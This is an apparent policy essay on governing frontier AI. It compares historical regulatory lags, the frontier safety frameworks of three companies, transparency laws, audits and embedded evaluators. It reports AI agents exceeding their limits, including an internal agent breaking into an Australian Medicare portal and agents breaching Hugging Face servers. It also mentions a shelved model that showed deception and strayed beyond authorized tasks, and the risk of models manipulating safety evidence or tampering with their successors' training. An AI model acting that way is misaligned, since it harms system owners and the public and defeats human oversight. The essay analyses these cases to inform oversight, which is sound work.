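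Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. On October 15, 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs. Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses the amendment as its example of an "off-the-shelf" agreement, because a US-led draft was ready years before an agreement was politically possible, and having it ready sped up the eventual agreement.

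The drafting was more complicated than that. The environmental policy group IGSD (2016) credits Micronesia and Mauritius, along with Morocco, with the first proposal in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico then submitted their own, and by July 2016 delegates were considering four rival drafts, including one each from India and the European Union. Expert advisers to the negotiations estimated that the proposed schedules for developing countries would avoid between 26 and 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, depending on which one governments chose.

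Having drafts still helped. Delegates in 2016 could compare written schedules and their costs, and had an existing treaty to attach the result to. But seven years passed between the first draft and the agreement. UNEP's *Kigali* puts the growth of HFC emissions without controls at over 10 percent a year, enough to nearly double them in that time. The delay was tolerable because HFCs then made up a small share of the world's greenhouse emissions, but it would be much less tolerable for a danger that could do most of its damage in one year.

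### Nuclear and biological weapons

Governments tried early to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. The plan included inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The commission adopted it on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a contemporary newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it was effectively dead by early 1947, according to a US Department of Energy history.

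In August 1945, Stalin started a crash program to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, quotes the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew President Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The plan might have failed even if it had come a year or two earlier. The physicist Niels Bohr had taken his worries about an arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before anyone had a bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world.

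The commission dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was set up in 1957, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an online forum post, describes it as a much weaker substitute. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors checked mainly what they declared. Iraq was one of these countries. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons program, part of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years.

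In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a government has not declared. The agency needed only six years to produce it because it already had inspectors, laboratories and legal agreements with most of the countries concerned. But it took the 1991 Gulf War to expose the weakness of inspecting only declared sites, and each country can still decline to sign the protocol.

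The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has never had an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining. Governments began negotiating inspections in the 1990s, but the talks ended in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research.

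Inspecting for biological weapons was always going to be hard, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. By 2001, a large biotechnology industry with secrets to protect also opposed it. That industry had barely existed when governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

### The lags compared

| Arrangement | Count starts | Count ends | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug amendments | Thalidomide story reaches the US press, July 1962 | Passed, October 1962 | 3 months |
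| US drug safety law | Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Signed, June 1938 | 8 months |
| US aviation agency | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Operating, December 1958 | 30 months |
| Additional Protocol | Iraq's program found, 1991 | Model text approved, 1997 | 6 years |
| Kigali Amendment | First draft, 2009 | Adopted, October 2016 | 7 years |
| Montreal Protocol | First warnings, early 1970s | Adopted, September 1987 | About 15 years |
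| US chemicals reform | Original Act, 1976 | Reformed, June 2016 | 40 years |
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Dead by early 1947 | Never adopted |
| Biological weapons inspections | Convention, 1972 | Talks end, 2001 | Never adopted |

The short lags at the top are a misleading guide for planning. Congress could act within months in 1938 and 1962 because it had already debated most of the issues. The 1938 law passed five years after the first bill, and Kefauver's hearings, which led to the 1962 law, began in 1959. The United States had been trying to modernize air traffic control since the late 1940s, so creating the agency took about a decade. A government that starts drafting after a disaster should expect a lag closer to these longer figures.

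Rules also take time to carry out after they are adopted. The FDA needed 22 years to clear most of its backlog of old drugs, and the EPA is still behind ten years after its reform. For an AI arrangement, how quickly the agency can hire matters more than the date of adoption.

Anyone can pick cases like these to fit a conclusion. Without chemicals and biological weapons, the set would support waiting until a disaster makes the politics easy. Leaving out drugs and aviation instead would suggest that late rules nearly always fail. The domestic cases here are all American. The successes are famous partly because a law followed the disaster, and disasters that led to no law get less attention. The set also has no case of a government regulating early against a danger that never appeared, because few people write histories of those. This biases the set toward early action. The fall in drug approvals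 after 1962 is the only real sign here of the harm too much regulation can do.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, whose result one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how people made decisions along the way instead of relying mainly on the outcome. Their advice also suits the other cases, since nine rows are too few to infer a success rate. Inferences about why something happened in a particular case are much safer, for example that the FDA could recover the elixir because it had field staff, or that the EPA tested few chemicals because it had to make the case for each test.

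### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

In most cases where rules made late succeeded, the harm was visible and society could survive it, the number of firms was manageable, an agency already existed, and draft rules were ready to pass. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Visibility depends on the kind of harm. Doctors in Tulsa noticed the sulfanilamide deaths within weeks, and investigators could link them because the victims had taken the same labeled product. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers might be about as easy to identify. A pathogen designed with a model's help would carry no such label, and automated research inside a company might produce nothing that outsiders could see. Zaidi and Dafoe give this difference in visibility as one reason nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI. Everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb did to a city, while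 accident risks from AI are subtler and might produce no comparable example in time.

A late rule also helps only if there is still harm left to prevent after the first disaster. Six gallons of the elixir killed more than 100 people, and officials then recovered the other 234 gallons. A company that runs a model on its own servers could withdraw it in much the same way, but not a model whose weights it has released. No later law would undo an engineered pandemic. Waiting for a disaster to create political will is reasonable for harms on the scale of the elixir, but it is a terrible plan when the first disaster might kill millions.

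The small number of firms at the frontier looks favorable, but history supports this condition less than the others. The drug laws worked in an industry with many manufacturers because each new drug had to go through one office. Chemicals had an office too, but tens of thousands of products were already on the market when it opened. For AI, the important factor is probably how long dangerous abilities stay with companies that a regulator can find. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Getting the US aviation agency running took more than twice that long.

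Existing agencies are a weaker point. Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test models under agreements with developers. Chatham House recommends giving them formal roles in crisis response as well as research. An institute that depends on such agreements is rather like the EPA under the 1976 Act. The EPA asked chemical companies to volunteer basic safety data, and in 2009 GAO still counted over 200 widely produced chemicals whose data no company had agreed to provide. Legal powers would help, but the EPA's experience after 2016 suggests that an agency also needs enough qualified staff before the deadlines begin. AI companies also want to hire the few people qualified to examine frontier models.

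AI does better on having texts ready to adopt, at least within the United States, where other legislatures can copy California's SB 53. There are plenty of international proposals too, but governments have not spent seven years narrowing their differences over them, as they had with HFCs by the time they met in Kigali. Chatham House, like Stix, finds that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms, which fits both the drug and aviation cases.

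The chemicals reform suggests that reform does not always require a disaster. Companies facing different rules in each state may come to want a single federal law, and may accept stronger duties if that law overrides state laws on the same matter (preemption). AI companies could reach that point as more states pass laws like SB 53. In the chemicals case, the EPA's failure to meet a deadline has opened the way for states to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). If an AI law also let states regulate when the federal regulator missed a deadline, companies would have a reason to want that regulator to be well staffed.

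These conditions were not enough to save the Baruch Plan. The harm was plainly visible, few countries could build a bomb, and a detailed American report had supplied a draft by March 1946. The plan failed because the Soviet Union, which had a veto, expected to be better off with its own bomb. The Kigali Amendment was easier to agree on because the fund could compensate developing countries for the cost of switching, and no country considered HFCs militarily important.

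Many governments talk about AI more the way Stalin and Truman thought about the bomb. Abiri describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race, and argues that this belief is mistaken because a lead of only months is not worth the danger. Abiri may be right about the lead, but a government that believes it can win the race will still act on that belief. Leaving a treaty between rivals until late is therefore a bad idea, though even an early start may not save it.

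A weaker institution may be achievable in the meantime. The IAEA had far less power than Baruch wanted, and it missed Iraq's program. But when the program was discovered, governments already had an inspectorate, and they strengthened it in six years. The biological weapons negotiators had no inspectorate to build on after 1972, and they failed to create one.

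## What company safety frameworks already commit to

Developers wrote most of the existing rules about what happens when a frontier model reaches a capability threshold. In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes which thresholds it watches for and what it will do at each. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. California now requires large developers to publish one, but the companies still choose most of its contents.

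Like the early IAEA, these frameworks are weak but already operating. Whether anyone can build something stronger on them depends on what they commit companies to do and whether companies keep those commitments when doing so hurts their business.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets four thresholds. The first covers AI that can help people with an undergraduate science background make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can replace the few experts who could design new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, although Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

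For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that even a leading state could not steal their model weights and cause a catastrophe with them. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish reports with outside review. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

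OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development of one that reaches Critical. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this structure more sensible than the previous version's, but objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

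In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but the newer document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The EU's code of practice lists manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, so OpenAI seems to have brought the category back because of the law.

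The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models with advanced AI research abilities, it also requires a safety case before large-scale use inside the company.

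| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research; loss of control (exploratory) |
| How the company judges a crossing | An overall argument from tests and other evidence, in a report every three to six months | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
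| What must then exist | The safeguards in Anthropic's own plan; the stricter list is only a recommendation | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use for AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
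| How the text changes | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The safety group recommends changes and company leaders decide | Google revises it |

In all three cases, the company that built the model decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and can also change the threshold. Anthropic has the most elaborate checks. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the Trust the general power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Since April the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not used this power for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk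 Report*.

These commitments give outsiders little warning when a framework changes. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for automated AI research is the best test of how these documents work, because Anthropic now says it has met its own. Under the July policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

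In the policy's example of doubling, a developer's compute use and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the developer would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

This requires far more than doubling researchers' output. If compute still only triples, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of improvement at the old rate. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labor and experimental compute matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range for the increase in labor is roughly four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's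 staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

The equal weighting is only an assumption, and informal reports of this kind are often too generous. But even at the bottom of Cotra's range, researchers would be working four times as fast before this alarm went off, so a government that waited for it would be starting late.

Anthropic has also repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote it in February 2026. The April update clarified that overall progress had to double, not researchers' productivity, according to Anthropic's log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The July update added that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Both changes make sense because Anthropic wants the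 threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but each also ruled out an easier way of meeting it in the months when the company was getting close.

The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold began with the company's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15.

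*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. So METR did not catch Anthropic hiding a clear crossing. Still, a reader told "less than two" would not have guessed 1.97, and nobody can measure research progress to within two percent.

On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a more direct estimate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did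 not take part in the assessment, concluded the next day that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Zinner traces Anthropic's changing position through three securities filings, made as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

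Relying on expectations is sensible, because test results would show an acceleration only after the research that caused it was done. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic does not name the future models in its filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

The announcement's effect is also unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic based its announcement on the pace of progress across models, and it does not think its newest released model has crossed that threshold. On a literal reading of the policy, the company could therefore meet the threshold without triggering the review.

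Google DeepMind's framework has a comparable level, for AI that speeds up progress substantially beyond its historical rate. In October, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29 and reported by The News International, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

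Both statements could be true. AI may be doing more of the work while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the total pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the phrase loosely, to mean any help that AI gives in building its successor. A regulator would need the underlying data to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI sets its Critical level much higher. One way to reach it is to achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three companies with identical research programs could therefore report three different results, each correct under that company's framework. Governments that want to compare the results will need a common definition.

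### Commitments under pressure

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The October 2024 version had described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Both versions had a footnoted exception under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

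On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety framework, which replaced its unilateral commitment to pause with public goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

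This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. However, Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the commitment, and it concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. A promise to stop is only very useful if the company keeps it after learning that stopping is expensive, and Anthropic dropped this one before it was tested.

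Anthropic's policy still includes some conditional promises to delay development. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it can match them. Neither condition looks likely to hold, because several companies are close behind one another and know little about each other's safeguards. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in any other circumstances.

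Anthropic had relaxed a requirement before. On May 14, 2025, it changed its stricter security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model barely affected the risk. This may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed the standard because its security was not ready.

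OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a flagship release even when competitors are close. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause, because OpenAI lost weeks rather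 than years. Withholding a model from customers also does not remove the risks of using it internally.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement on November 18 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported its central charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February rewrite. Anthropic's basic answer, already in its policy, is that leaving the race would put less careful developers in the lead. That answer would be more convincing if the company had firmly committed to stop in circumstances that were likely to arise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan. On that reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with employee-like access inside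 the company, but will not slow down alone.

A shared promise might solve this, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, was an attempt at one, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Breaking it is not an offense, and it gives officials no power to inspect laboratories or stop training runs. A company that doubts its rivals' restraint therefore has much the same reason to press ahead as before.

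### Slowing down together

Competitors that agree to slow down also risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact between rivals to delay better products closely resembles a pact to restrict output, which courts treat severely. A safety motive is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

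Each company may still slow down on its own. Legal risk arises when one company's restraint depends on another's promise, which is the arrangement a company worried about its rivals wants. Anthropic's conditional commitments are probably legally safer because it adopted and published them alone, though a plaintiff could try to portray them as an invitation to collude.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace of capability improvements, and leaders of several rival companies backed the call. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that these public statements of support amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit may fail, because courts usually require more than parallel public statements to infer an agreement, but it still gives every company's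 lawyers a reason to advise against talking to competitors about pace.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have been thinking of different kinds of work. Companies can share a test method or warn each other about a dangerous flaw with fairly little legal risk because neither does much to reduce competition, whereas a joint pause would reduce it deliberately.

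In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to this question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Agencies can issue guidance sooner because they don't need Congress to act. But guidance mainly covers what the agencies themselves will challenge, and it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing. An exemption could stop them, but it requires a statute, and a loosely written one could protect ordinary collusion.

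Companies that obey a law requiring every developer to wait are not making an agreement with each other. Such a law is probably a better route to a long pause than an exemption. Guidance on sharing safety information is still worth issuing now, since it takes little effort to issue and is easy to correct.

### What a company can write after a crossing

A company can postpone much of its framework. It can change the format of a report, the list of people who must approve a release or the definition of the next threshold within a few weeks, as Anthropic's five versions of its framework in 2026 show. If it has already built filters for a model that runs on its own servers, it can also tighten them after release. Writing detailed rules years ahead may do harm. Anthropic abandoned lists of required controls for future models because it found them too rigid, and had earlier dropped fixed tests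 because they went out of date.

Security can't wait in the same way, because a company needs time to redesign its networks, limit what each employee can reach and change how researchers work, and a thief who takes the weights in the meantime keeps them. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched its ambitious security research projects, seven months before it declared the threshold met. That was a reasonable head start for research, but such projects are some way from a working defense against a state.

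Records of development work also have to exist beforehand. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, misconduct by insiders and suspicious behavior by the models. If a model tampered with its successor's training before logging began, investigators might never find out.

The baseline for measuring acceleration also has to exist in advance. Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Once AI does much of the research, that pace can no longer be measured directly. A company that never recorded it would have to reconstruct it from whatever data survived, and would have a strong incentive to choose a flattering version. Developers should record their baselines now, in a form that outsiders can check, even if they disagree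 about which threshold to set.

Test methods improve only over several rounds of use and criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer as a no. METR published this review in May, about three months after Anthropic's report, and models' abilities can change a lot in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

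Anthropic's policy raises another problem with developing the tests later. By the time a model crosses the automated-research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and may be good at deception, so the company would need to consider whether they had manipulated its evidence. People can validate a test much more easily while they still understand the model and can do the analysis without it.

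For a commitment to stop to be binding, a company has to make it before crossing the threshold, and someone outside the company has to be able to enforce it. Drafting the commitment takes only an afternoon, but waiting makes it harder to make, because a company that has just crossed the threshold has more to lose by stopping than it ever had before. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November 19.

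## Seeing what developers have built

A company that has crossed a threshold has reasons to keep quiet about it, so governments need other ways to find out. Rules requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents are quick to set up. Independent audits and examiners who work inside a company for months take longer to arrange but can reveal much more. Sometimes governments can learn what a company has decided to hide only from employees who come forward.

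### The transparency laws

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different, but the governor approved it only on condition of an amendment that brought it close to California's law. The amendment became law in March 2026. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July.

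All three laws require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. California also requires them to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. That may be the law's most useful requirement for overseeing automated research, because the danger begins before any release.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

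| | Who must report incidents | Deadline | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
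| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Separate limit for repeat violations | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The state fines are small. A large developer under these laws has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue for the year.

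Published frameworks were the quickest of these tools to introduce. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, partly because companies had already written frameworks. But according to a California Legislature analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply with a framework that commits it to very little. The law firm Akerman adds that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

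SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban would cover a crude lie, but probably not a gap as small as the one between Anthropic's public and private estimates of its speed-up in August.

Someone must also read incident reports and act on them. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose first annual report to legislators is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Legislators could therefore wait a year for their first overview of incidents under the law.

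A federal law may replace all three. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and override them, a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would impose similar reporting duties and create a system of outside auditors. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the bill would also authorize $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run it. A single recipient with technical staff would probably make better use of the reports than three state offices. But if the federal law overrode the state laws before the agency was ready, nobody would receive the reports. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the agency starts work.

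### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

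OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. In July, a group of its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

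According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, the deadlines would have worked out as follows.

| Rule | Report due | Would the rule have applied? |
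|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | August 15 | No, because neither law was in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | Doubtful, because the agent was internal and the breach was in Australia |
| California, 15 days | August 27 | Probably not, because the breach fell short of a critical safety incident |
| What OpenAI did | September 10 | |

California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but no public evidence suggests that this agent did so. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California. The state may pass reports to its legislature, its governor,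 the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments, according to the text on the legal site CounselStack.

So no law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by counting a model's unauthorized entry into someone else's computer as an incident, however little damage it does, and requiring the developer to notify the owner. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could include such a rule.

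A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had not documented the breach until day 54. With a 72-hour deadline from that point, Australia would still have waited 57 days. To shorten that wait further, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they ran. An incident-reporting law should therefore also require monitoring, because otherwise a company can have fewer incidents to report simply by looking less carefully for them.

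Very short deadlines often lead to incomplete or wrong reports. The usual solution is a brief first notice followed by a fuller account, as in the EU code.

### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check whether a developer is following its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements for giving auditors access, retaining records and publishing results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift away from relying on what developers report about themselves. The audit duty starts about eighteen months after the governor signed the law, and the first results will arrive later.

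*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

This is a good reason not to let an auditor certify a model as safe. But many useful questions do not depend on that science. An auditor can check whether a company kept its logs, ran the pre-release tests it had promised, and told its board about the results. Audits could begin with these questions while researchers work on the harder ones, and the auditors would learn how the companies operate.

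### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can look for problems that the company's framework does not mention. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best public example of what such access can achieve, although the assessment began before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access.

Between mid-August and late October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full time at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

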